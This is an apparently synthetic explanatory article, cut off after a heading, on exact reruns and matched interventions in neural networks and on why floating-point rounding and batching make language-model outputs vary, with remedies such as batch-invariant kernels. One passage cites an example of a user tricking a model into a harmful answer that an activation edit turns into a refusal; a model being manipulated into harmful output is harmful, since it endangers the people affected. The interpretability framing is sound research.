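# Exact reruns and matched interventions in neural networks, compared with experiments on animals

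## Why rerunning one network answers a question an animal experiment cannot

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, which then stay the same unless someone changes them. A researcher can therefore study what one part of a network does by running the network twice on the same input, changing a single internal value in the second run, and comparing the results.

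An *exact rerun* is a second run of the same network on the same input that produces the same numbers, bit for bit. A *matched intervention* is a rerun in which the experimenter changes one thing and everything that does not depend on that change stays the same. Neuroscientists also change one thing and watch what follows, for instance by damaging brain tissue or switching neurons on and off with light, but they cannot return an animal to the state it was in before the experiment.

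### The missing half of the comparison

Suppose an experimenter wants to know what a treatment does to one unit, such as a patient, a plot of land, or a mouse on a given morning. The unit has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), the result it would give with the treatment, and Y(0), the result it would give without it. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference, Y(1) - Y(0). The unit either gets the treatment or does not, so the experimenter sees only one of the two numbers. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) illustrates it with a table in which each patient's row has one number and one question mark, and the column for the effect has only question marks.

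Holland gives the example of a ten-year-old who spends a year on a new arithmetic course. Nobody will ever know how that child would have scored after a year of the old one. With a light switch, anyone can see the room both dark and lit, but comparing the two shows the switch's effect only if the light would otherwise have stayed off. Someone who had just watched the light flicker for no reason would doubt that.

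There are two usual ways around the problem. One is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit. The experimenter randomly assigns many units to treatment or control, and the difference between the group means estimates the average of Y(1) - Y(0) over the population. Drug trials work this way. But the average may not match the effect on any individual. A drug that makes half the mice ten seconds faster in a maze and the other half ten seconds slower has an average effect of zero. Holland accepted that if the effect varies a lot and we care about one particular unit, the average may be irrelevant, however well we estimate it.

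The other way is to test the same unit twice and assume that it has not changed in between. Holland split this into two assumptions, that the untreated result does not depend on when it is measured (*temporal stability*) and that the first test does not affect the second (*causal transience*). A laboratory can also use two units and assume that they are interchangeable, which is one reason for preparing specimens so carefully. Holland regarded all of these assumptions as untestable. Careful work can make them believable but not certain, and they are especially hard to defend for animals, which learn from the first test, get tired and grow older.

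### The parts of a language model

Most of the networks discussed here are *transformers*, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A *forward pass* is one computation from the input tokens to scores for the next token. An *activation* is any number or vector that the network computes during that pass.

The computation runs through a stack of *layers*. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write what a layer does in one line:

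z(l) = z(l-1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here z is the *residual stream*, a running sum that the network keeps for each token position. Layer l computes an attention output a(l) and the output m(l) of a small feed-forward network, then adds both to the sum, which later layers take as input. The attention part consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel. Only heads move information between token positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. A *component* is any part whose output an experimenter can replace, such as a head, a whole layer or a single neuron.

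After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into one score, or *logit*, for each candidate next token. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. So if one token's logit is higher than another's by d, the first token is e^d times as probable as the second. Many experiments measure their outcome by the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer.

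The program produces text by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the input and running another forward pass. It either always picks the highest-scoring token (*greedy decoding*, or temperature zero) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (*sampling*).

### Four things to hold fixed

With these parts in place, the output of a run is a function of four things:

output = f(x, w, r, a)

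The input tokens are x, the weights are w, and r stands for any random draws. The last argument, a, is how the computer carries out the arithmetic, including which chips and software it uses and the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *BlockLock* (2026), which describes a method for making language models reproducible, therefore guarantees identical logits only when the hardware, software versions and numerical precision are fixed.

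An ordinary forward pass makes no random draws; the program makes them when it samples a token. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes a small network as a *deterministic causal model*, a set of variables in which fixed functions compute each variable from others. An intervention replaces one of those functions, for example with a constant, and the rest of the computation follows from the change. A given input and intervention therefore determine the value of every activation. The network's program is itself the causal model, whereas researchers in medicine or economics have to guess at theirs.

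Suppose a mouse finds a hidden platform in 40 seconds on Monday. On Tuesday the experimenter silences a small patch of its brain, and it takes 46 seconds. On Wednesday, with the patch working again, it takes 31. The estimated effect of the silencing is 6 seconds with Monday as the baseline, or 15 with Wednesday. If the mouse was improving steadily, the effect was about 10 seconds, but nobody can check how fast it would have been on Tuesday with its brain left alone.

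Suppose an experimenter gives a network the prompt "The capital of France is" and, with no intervention, the logit for "Paris" is 5.1 higher than the logit for "Rome". The experimenter repeats the run with the output of one attention head set to zero, and the difference falls to 3.4. A third run, without the intervention, gives a difference identical to the first, down to the last bit.

| Unit | Y(1), treated | Y(0), untreated | Effect |
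|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse on Tuesday | 46 seconds | ? | ? |
| The network on this prompt | 3.4 | 5.1 | -1.7 |

"Paris" went from about 164 times as likely as "Rome" to about 30 times as likely. This change is the effect of this head on this prompt, and measuring it required no averaging and no second specimen.

The two runs still happen at different moments, so the experimenter is still using Holland's second way out, but the assumption can now be tested. Running the untreated case before and after the treated one shows whether anything drifted, and the difference between the two untreated runs can be exactly zero. Beckers (2025) makes a similar point about prompts in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*. Nobody can turn back time and ask a model a different question on the same occasion, but at temperature zero the model is, at least approximately, a function from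 prompt to text, so asking the other question later shows what it would have answered.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that potential outcomes and causal models of this kind give the same effects when each unit corresponds to one setting of the background variables. For a network, the unit is therefore the whole combination of x, w, r and a, so changing even one word of the prompt produces a different unit with its own effect.

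A small calculation by Schölkopf and von Kügelgen shows why the random part belongs in the list. Let Y = 3X + U, where U is background noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose someone observes X = 2 and Y = 6.5. The noise on that occasion must have been 0.5, so Y would have been 3.5 if X had been 1. A new trial with X set to 1 would draw new noise and give a value scattered around 3, so it would not show what Y would have been on the first occasion. In a patient, U covers everything about the body that no one measured, and a doctor can infer it only by trusting the equation. In a network, U consists of random draws that the experimenter can save and reuse.

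The advantage disappears when the treatment is a choice made in training. To learn what a model would have answered if its developers had trained it with another setting, researchers have to train another model with that setting. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) points out that this soon becomes prohibitively expensive, and the fundamental problem of causal inference then returns, because researchers can see the predictions for any one input under only a few settings.

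Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are more sceptical of this approach. They hold that claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt, under an intervention nobody observed, remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", and that most published experiments support only statements about average effects over a set of prompts. They also object that a counterfactual means little until someone specifies what stays fixed. The four arguments do specify this for a single forward pass, and one of the paper's own examples supports that. In the example, a user has tricked a model into a harmful answer, and changing an activation makes it refuse the same prompt. They accept that the change would have caused a refusal in that forward pass, but not that it would do so on other prompts, or that the experimenter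 has found "the" refusal mechanism. That distinction seems right. A rerun settles what the network computes under an intervention, but it can settle claims about "refusal" or "honesty" only once someone has shown which activations those words correspond to.

### Olah's comparison with neuroscience

Being able to see both outcomes is one of several reasons networks are easier to study than brains. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks and co-founded the AI company Anthropic, listed six in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), though he admitted to knowing little about neuroscience. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without recording noise or synapses that tire, and can return to the same unchanged neurons if they forgot something. They know the strength of every connection, while neuroscientists are still struggling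 to map which neurons connect. Many neurons share the same weights, so there are fewer distinct ones to study. Researchers can learn what a chosen neuron responds to by building an input that activates it as strongly as possible. They can also switch off or edit any neuron.

Finally, different laboratories can study the identical network. Two neuroscientists who work on the same species still study different brains, and one who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it. Olah's colleagues all know that neuron 4c:447 in the image network InceptionV1 detects cars, and anyone with a copy of the network can check this.

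Some of this depends on the network. Olah counts about 1,000 distinct neurons for early vision in InceptionV1, compared with some 150 million in the corresponding human brain area, V1, but InceptionV1 is a type of image network that reuses its weights unusually heavily. Laboratories can also share a network only if its developer has released the weights. Even then, two laboratories with different chips share w but not a, so they have the same network but may get slightly different numbers.

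Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, agree that researchers can measure and manipulate the smallest parts of a network with perfect precision, "in stark contrast to weather, brains, or economies". They add that the low-level causal facts about a network are in a sense already all known, yet don't explain to a human reader why it behaves as it does. McGrath and colleagues describe the difficulties as almost the opposite of those in ordinary causal research. The causal model is certain down to the last parameter, but there are billions of parameters and hardly any of them has an obvious meaning. In the blog post *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist who heard Olah speak at a 2026 conference grants that language models allow far more controlled experiments than a mouse does, but would still rather understand worms.

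### Same bits, same text, same distribution

People who say that a run "repeated" can mean at least three things.

The strictest standard requires the numbers to agree bit for bit. *Vosti* (2026), a study of deterministic language-model software, tests this by comparing the complete list of next-token logits from two runs. A looser standard requires the two runs to produce the same text, token for token. In the invented example, greedy decoding prints "Paris" with or without the attention head, so a comparison of texts would find no effect. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) keeps the two standards apart by reporting both how many different texts a set of runs produced and how far the probabilities of the top five tokens drifted between runs. The loosest of the three standards allows the texts to differ from run to run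 but requires each possible answer to keep the same probability.

Papers use "bitwise" in different ways. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "bitwise replay" to mean identical tokens or output bytes, so only the text has to match. *BlockLock* and *Vosti* apply "bitwise" to the logits from which the tokens are chosen. Readers have to check whether an experiment compared text or logits.

How closely a rerun must match the original depends on the size and kind of effect being measured. Measuring what one component contributes on one prompt requires bit-identical or nearly identical reruns. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model not to say a word can backfire, copied activations between runs on 250 prompts and checked that a run with nothing copied gave exactly the original probability. If that probability had been off by one percentage point, a measured effect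 of one point would have been meaningless. But noise in the fifth decimal place would not obscure a drop of 1.7 in a logit difference.

An engineer tracking down a bug or an auditor reconstructing an incident needs a rerun to produce identical text, because one different token can change everything after it. For a question about rates, such as how often a model refuses a certain kind of request, it is enough for reruns to have the same distribution of outputs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that this is often the more relevant standard, provided that the variation reflects the model's own uncertainty and not numerical noise. However, an experimenter who relies on it is again comparing averages, as Holland described, and needs enough samples from each condition to distinguish a real difference from chance.

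## Why the same prompt can give different numbers

Someone who sends a language model the same prompt twice at temperature zero may still get two different texts. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, and the weights and the prompt have not changed, so of the four arguments in output = f(x, w, r, a), only a, the way the computer carries out the arithmetic, can differ. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates this source of variation from sampling because a user can often repeat random draws by fixing the seed they start from, but a seed does not control how a company's servers carry out the arithmetic.

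### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers store most fractions as *floating-point numbers*, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. After each addition, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store. In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at an AI company published a post on the consequences, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which gives this example:

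(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers of that size are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 changes nothing and the subtraction leaves 0. In the second line the large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. The same thing happens on a smaller scale with less extreme numbers. When the post's eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, are added in 10,000 shuffled orders, they give 102 different answers, all extremely close to zero.

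Language models usually run with far fewer digits than that. The common 16-bit format BF16 stores 7 binary digits after the leading one. Another 16-bit format, FP16, stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1, where the result depends on the order of addition in BF16 but not in FP32. Between 1 and 2, BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding 1 gives 1.0078 after rounding. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds to 1 again. In FP32 both orders give exactly the same number, close to 1.0043. More digits do not always help, since the sum of 0.1, -0.1 and 0.2 depends on the order in both formats.

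### The size of the batch sets the order

A forward pass consists largely of sums with thousands of terms, usually computed on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip with many cores that calculate at the same time. A program that runs on this chip, called a *kernel*, can give a whole sum to one core, or split it among several cores and then combine their results. For example, one core might add all 100 terms of a sum, or five cores might add 20 terms each. Both methods are correct, but they round at different points.

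Whether it is faster to split each sum across cores or give each core whole sums depends on how much other work there is. Servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*. A large batch has enough separate sums to keep every core busy without splitting any. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits the sums. Servers also add new requests and remove finished ones between steps, as *CoRun* (2026) describes, so the batch can change while a model is generating an answer.

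Software has *batch invariance* if a request gets the same numbers regardless of which other requests share its batch, but most software lacks it. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the top row of 2,048. Mathematically, the other rows don't affect the top row's result, but the two results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The difference was that large only because the example adds terms of up to a million that almost cancel.

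Many people had blamed these differences on the timing of parallel threads. If every core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, an operation called an *atomic add*, the order of the sum depends on which core finishes first, and this can change from run to run. Yuan and colleagues wrote that thread scheduling determines the order of the sum. Horace He and colleagues replied that the forward pass of a typical language model contains no atomic adds. When they multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result had the same bits. On their account the server is deterministic, so the same full set of requests would produce exactly the same outputs. But each user sees only one of those requests, so differences caused by changes in the server's load look random.

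Later tests mostly support He and colleagues. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reran models with unmodified software. The results were identical bit for bit when the processor model, software, number format, batch size and division of work among processors were fixed. Changing the number of neighbouring requests generally changed the numbers, but changing the words in them never did. Random timing can also change the numbers, though apparently this is rare. Some kernels for models with weights compressed to integers use atomic adds, and with those the numbers changed between runs under identical conditions. One such model became repeatable when Cankaya switched to a different kernel.

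The batch effect can also disappear by accident. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the gap between the two highest logits for a prompt run alone and then in a batch. With 384-token sequences, a batch of 16 changed the gap at 54% of steps, while a batch of 32 changed it at none. With 512-token sequences, no batch size they tried had any effect. Someone who tested only 512-token sequences would wrongly conclude that the system was batch-invariant. On Apple's graphics chips, the same kind of operation gave identical bits alone and in a batch, so the problem depends on how engineers write the software, not on rounding alone.

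### From the last digit to a different text

Thinking Machines Lab also gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The completions included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At token 103, 992 completions continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the different texts, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 later. With batch-invariant kernels, which are somewhat slower, all 1,000 completions were identical.

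The texts diverge where two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one configuration, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% under another. The first run therefore continued with "know" and the second with "have". From then on, each run was continuing a different text, and nothing makes the two texts converge again.

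Such flips are rare at any one step. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) ran five models at different batch sizes and compared the outputs with those of a batch-invariant reference run. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of steps flipped, counting only the steps before the texts diverged. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of mathematics problems, the rate was 0.48%. If every step carried that risk independently, half of all answers would diverge by token 144.

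In practice the risk is concentrated in a few steps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty recorded 62 flips in 32,640 steps with a small model in FP16. All of them happened where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, so one token was at most about 5% more probable than the other. Only 4.3% of steps were that close, and fewer than one in twenty of those flipped. However, near-ties do not explain every flip. Chu and colleagues tested a version of Qwen trained to reason at length, and in about 10% of its flips the token from the reference run was not among the batched run's top 50.

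A long answer is more likely to diverge because it contains more near-ties. Chu and colleagues tracked the vectors that attention layers store for each token for later tokens to read, and compared them with those of a reference run. The distance between the two sets stayed flat until the first flip, then jumped, growing about fortyfold at that token in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. This result counts against a steady build-up of error from token to token, although Yuan and colleagues write of errors accumulating during generation, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes small drifts that spread through layers and from one step to the next. Rounding errors do spread from layer to layer within a forward pass.

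### The same models under twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues have made the most detailed measurements of how this affects benchmark scores. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, two of them *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The models solved mathematics and programming problems from five benchmarks with greedy decoding. The team ran each model on two or four NVIDIA GPUs, either L40S or A100, with batches of 8, 16 or 32, and repeated all 12 combinations in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

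The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The standard deviation of accuracy is in percentage points. For answer length, measured in tokens, the team calculated the standard deviation for each problem and then averaged over the problems.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
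|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's summary understates the result. A standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 runs means the best and worst runs were at least 17 points apart. A researcher who tested one model on an A100 and another on an L40S could easily mistake a gap of that size for a difference in ability.

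The size of the benchmark strongly affects how much scores vary between runs. On AIME'24, a single problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was never above 1.6 points. At least 99% of the reasoning models' answers diverged somewhere, but the number of correct answers stayed about the same.

FP32 greatly reduced divergence but didn't eliminate it. On MATH500, the first reasoning model's answers diverged on 99.6% of problems in BF16 and 5.8% in FP32, according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives 2.2% for FP32). On the hardest programming problems, 24% and 30% of the two reasoning models' answers still diverged in FP32. They diverged much later than in BF16, after an average of 5,808 tokens instead of 44 for the first model.

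### Noise that leaves the text unchanged

Rounding also changes the probabilities at steps where no token flips. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities by running each test prompt 50 times among randomly chosen other prompts, using four models on four types of processor. They stopped comparing where the texts diverged. The highest and lowest values were less than 0.01% apart for about 90% of the recorded probabilities, but the range reached 5% for roughly 1% of them.

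The large shifts occurred when a token's probability was between about 20% and 80%. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, but the softmax formula turns the same change in logits into a larger change in probability near 50%. For example, if there are only two candidate tokens and rounding raises the difference between their logits by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, while 99% becomes 99.1%. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion weights.

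In a matched intervention, an experimenter who runs the untreated case alone and the treated case in a batch will measure the batch's effect together with the treatment's, even if both runs print the same text. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty moved a small model from running alone to a batch of 32, the gap between its top two logits changed with a standard deviation of 0.084 in BF16, 0.011 in FP16 and 0.000012 in FP32. The smallest change they saw was exactly 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. These ratios are expected, because FP16 has 3 more binary digits of precision than BF16, and FP32 has 13 more than FP16. In BF16, an effect of 0.1 on a logit difference would be hard to distinguish from the batch's effect.

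Nobody has a general rule for which batch sizes produce the most variation. Yuan and colleagues found less variation with larger batches, Fu and colleagues found more, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. The three teams measured slightly different things. Yuan's team held the batch size fixed and varied the type and number of GPUs, Fu's team varied the neighbouring prompts on a single processor, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared each batch with a prompt run alone.

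### Models that route tokens to experts

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers contain a set of small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of a single one. A *router* scores the experts for each token and sends the token to only the top few. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each such layer and uses 8 per token. If the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts have almost the same score, a rounding difference can swap them, and the token then goes through a different set of weights.

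In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same texts through that model in two software packages, one for generating text and one for training. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. When the team made the training package reuse the generation package's choices of expert, a standard measure of the disagreement between the two packages' probabilities fell by half, almost to the level of a similar model without experts. These figures compare two programs, so they do not show how often changing the batch would have the same effect. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) reports that dividing the same training run among processors differently also changed the final model, about 80% as much as a new random seed did.

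Some methods for running mixture-of-experts models make a request's output depend on what other users wrote. One method limits how many tokens each expert accepts. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows that other requests can then fill an expert and force a token elsewhere. Requests near the end of the batch are the most vulnerable. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) uses such limits to speed up models, and in one version discards tokens that arrive after an expert is full. *BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) loads a fixed number of experts for the whole batch, choosing those it predicts will matter most to all the tokens together. If a token's top-ranked expert isn't loaded, the token goes to the next-highest-ranked expert that is.

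Fixing the order of addition would not remove this dependence on the rest of the batch, because it is part of the routing method. The dependence could also spoil an experiment that puts the treated and untreated cases in the same batch, since changing an activation in one could change which experts the other gets. But mixture-of-experts models can avoid it. Qwen3-235B is one such model, and it produced a single text in the Feynman test once the kernels were batch-invariant.

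### One machine and several machines

On one machine with the same software, different numbers usually come from a change in the number of requests in the batch or in how the server splits a long prompt. Atomic adds are a rarer cause. Some software also times several ways of doing a calculation and keeps the fastest, which can differ from run to run. When Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated such a search on the same GPU in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, it picked a different method for one of nine calculations.

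Moving to another GPU model changes more. NVIDIA warns that the same function with the same inputs may not give identical bits on a different chip design. The software may choose different kernels, and matrix-multiplication circuits round differently from one generation to the next. Cooper and colleagues used NVIDIA's standard library to run seven FP32 matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100. None gave the same bits on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, at least 88% of the output numbers differed, though by no more than about 5 millionths of the output's scale.

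Cankaya got identical results from two GPUs of the same model, A100s rented from different companies, which rules out small manufacturing differences as the cause of differing numbers. Running successive layers on different GPUs didn't change the results either, because it only moves finished numbers from one GPU to the next. Splitting the sums within a layer among several GPUs can change the order of addition, and therefore the result. New software can also change that order. Major updates to NVIDIA's libraries changed the activations Cankaya compared by 1 to 5%.

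Sometimes the results differ because the prompt has changed, not because of the arithmetic. The standard template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date into the text the model receives, so a test that runs past midnight uses a different prompt from then on. Cooper and colleagues saw differences between GPUs on as many as 37.6% of prompts in tests that ran over two days, and those differences disappeared when they fixed the date.

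## Making a run repeat exactly and checking that it does

A researcher who runs a model on their own hardware can hold constant most of what varies on a company's server. If the treated and untreated runs use the same machine, the same software and batches of the same shape, their numbers will usually agree bit for bit until the intervention takes effect. Exact agreement is harder to get when an experiment is too large to run one prompt at a time, or when someone else has to reproduce it on another machine.

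### What to fix and record

| Setting | What to record | What can change otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact revision of the files | Developers sometimes replace files under the same name |
| Input | The tokenizer version, the chat template and the final list of token numbers | A template can insert the current date |
| Software | Versions of PyTorch, NVIDIA's libraries and the program that runs the model | A new version may add numbers in another order |
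| Processors | The GPU model, the number of GPUs and how the software divides the network among them | Different chips use different kernels and circuits |
| Number format | The format of the weights and of the calculations | Rounding errors grow or shrink |
| Batch | The number of prompts, the length they are padded to and each prompt's position | Kernels split their sums differently |
| Mode | Whether the software compiles the network before running it | The compiler may substitute its own kernels |

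The list of token numbers is the best record of the input, because it includes everything that the template added.

A rerun needs exactly the same software versions as the original run. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), results may differ between releases of PyTorch, the library in which researchers write most networks, and even between single changes to its code. NVIDIA designed its matrix library to return the same bits every time on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores, but only within one version, according to documentation quoted in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*.

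### What deterministic settings cover

PyTorch also has a setting, `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms`, that makes it avoid operations whose results can change between two identical calls, such as those with atomic adds. This matters mostly for training and other methods that compute gradients. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how developers made entire training runs repeat: they turned this setting on, went back to an older version of an attention kernel and set fixed values for several options in NVIDIA's libraries.

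An ordinary forward pass rarely contains atomic adds, so the determinism setting has little effect there. The setting also doesn't stop a kernel from changing its order of addition when the batch grows, because a larger batch is a different call. Yuan and colleagues warn that results can still vary with such settings on. One of NVIDIA's libraries for adding numbers in parallel offers separate levels of determinism for repeated runs on one GPU and for runs on different GPUs.

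A setting may also have no effect on the code that performs the computation. Recent NVIDIA chips often carry out "FP32" multiplications in a format called TF32, which keeps only 10 binary digits of each input. Cooper and colleagues turned TF32 off in PyTorch, then ran kernels written in Triton, a separate language for GPU programs. All nine test multiplications still matched the TF32 result bit for bit unless they also specified the precision inside each kernel. The error was about 160 times as large as with true FP32.

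### Keeping the batch constant

The simplest remedy is to run every case in a batch of the same size, with every prompt padded to the same length. A batch of one is easiest, but it leaves most of the GPU's capacity unused. In an *LLM-42* test, ten simultaneous requests produced 845 tokens per second and eleven produced 931, so the eleventh request didn't slow the others down.

Dummy entries can keep a larger batch at a constant size. The system in *CoRun* processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in a batch that it always pads to 256 places. This works because most kernels are *position-invariant*, meaning that a prompt gets the same numbers in any place in the batch as long as the batch size stays the same. Two common exceptions are a method of adding up results from several GPUs and a type of attention kernel that splits long sequences among cores. The system replaces or restricts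 both.

The developers ran 32 prompts one at a time and then together on each of three large models. The tokens and their log probabilities matched exactly. The answers were at most 8 tokens long, so comparing tokens alone would have been a weak test, but comparing log probabilities also detects differences too small to change a token. The system was 15 to 324% faster than batch-invariant kernels on full workloads. When a batch held only one real request, the system was slower than those kernels if the batch had more than 64 places.

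For a matched intervention, the untreated and treated runs should use batches of the same shape, preferably with the prompt in the same place.

### Calculating in 32 bits

Running a model entirely in FP32 makes rounding errors much smaller, but Yuan and colleagues found that it takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. Their alternative, *LayerCast*, stores the weights of the large matrix multiplications in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before use, one matrix at a time. Every BF16 number is also an FP32 number, so the conversion adds no rounding error. LayerCast needed 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged between configurations.

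Cooper and colleagues measured how much the gap between the top two logits changed when the same model ran on a different type of GPU. The median change was 0.063 in BF16 and between 0.000018 and 0.000036 with LayerCast. Even with LayerCast, the gap was identical bit for bit at no more than 4% of token positions. LayerCast therefore makes the noise small enough for most experiments on a single forward pass, but it doesn't make reruns exact.

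### Kernels that ignore the batch

Batch-invariant kernels remove the batch's effect completely by adding each sum in the same order whatever else is running. Thinking Machines Lab wrote them for the three operations in a forward pass that involve long sums. One is normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Its kernel processes each vector on a single core, even if other cores are idle. For matrix multiplication, the team used one kernel configuration for matrices of every size, which made it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. *LLM-42* reports a 63% gap between the top speeds of the batch-invariant kernel and NVIDIA's on an H100.

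Attention is harder to make exactly repeatable. Each new token draws on all the tokens before it, so the sums get longer as the text does, and a single core would take too long to compute them. Kernels usually divide the earlier tokens evenly among however many cores they need. With 1,000 tokens and four cores, each core sums the terms for 250 tokens. If a larger batch leaves only two cores for this sequence, each sums the terms for 500, and the rounding changes.

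Always using four parts would not solve this, because software can process a token alone or together with later ones. If it processes the 1,000th token alone, it splits the sum after tokens 250, 500 and 750. If it processes that token in the same step as the next 200, it divides 1,200 tokens into four parts of 300, so the sum for token 1,000 is split after tokens 300, 600 and 900 instead.

Thinking Machines Lab instead fixed the size of the parts and let their number grow with the text. With a size of 256 tokens, the first 1,000 tokens make three parts of 256 and one of 232. The breaks come at 256, 512 and 768 no matter how many tokens the software processes at once.

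Software that splits long prompts across steps must cut them at the same boundaries. In an example from LMSYS, two prompts have 6,000 tokens each, a step can process at most 8,192 tokens, and each prompt is divided into parts of 2,048. Filling the first step would take in 2,192 tokens of the second prompt and cut that prompt's second part after 144 tokens. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, now stops at the last complete part and leaves the rest for the next step.

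Its developers tested the result on the model Qwen3-8B with three attention packages, running 50 trials of each test. The table shows how many different outputs they got in normal mode. Where a test used several prompts, each prompt has its own number.

| Attention package | One prompt, varying batch size | Three prompts in mixed batches | Four lengths of text from one document |
|---|---|---|---|
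| FlashInfer | 4 | 3, 3, 2 | 5, 8, 18, 2 |
| FlashAttention 3 | 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 10, 1 |
| Triton | 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 5, 4, 13, 2 |

In deterministic mode, all 24 numbers were 1. This is good evidence for the set as a whole but weaker evidence for any one entry, because two entries were already 1 in normal mode. Fifty trials can also miss a rare variant. In the Feynman test, 8 of 1,000 completions took the less common branch at token 103, and a sample of 50 would have missed it about two times in three.

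Deterministic mode slowed SGLang by an average of 34% with the two faster attention packages. When LMSYS published these results, the mode didn't yet support mixture-of-experts models or divide a network among more than two GPUs.

The other widely used open-source program, vLLM, now supports both. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta. Users turn it on by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel chips. The developers have tested several dozen models, including the mixture-of-experts models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. When several GPUs share a layer, the software adds their results in a fixed order, though it can't yet do this for vectors of certain unusual lengths.

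### Deterministic settings that still varied

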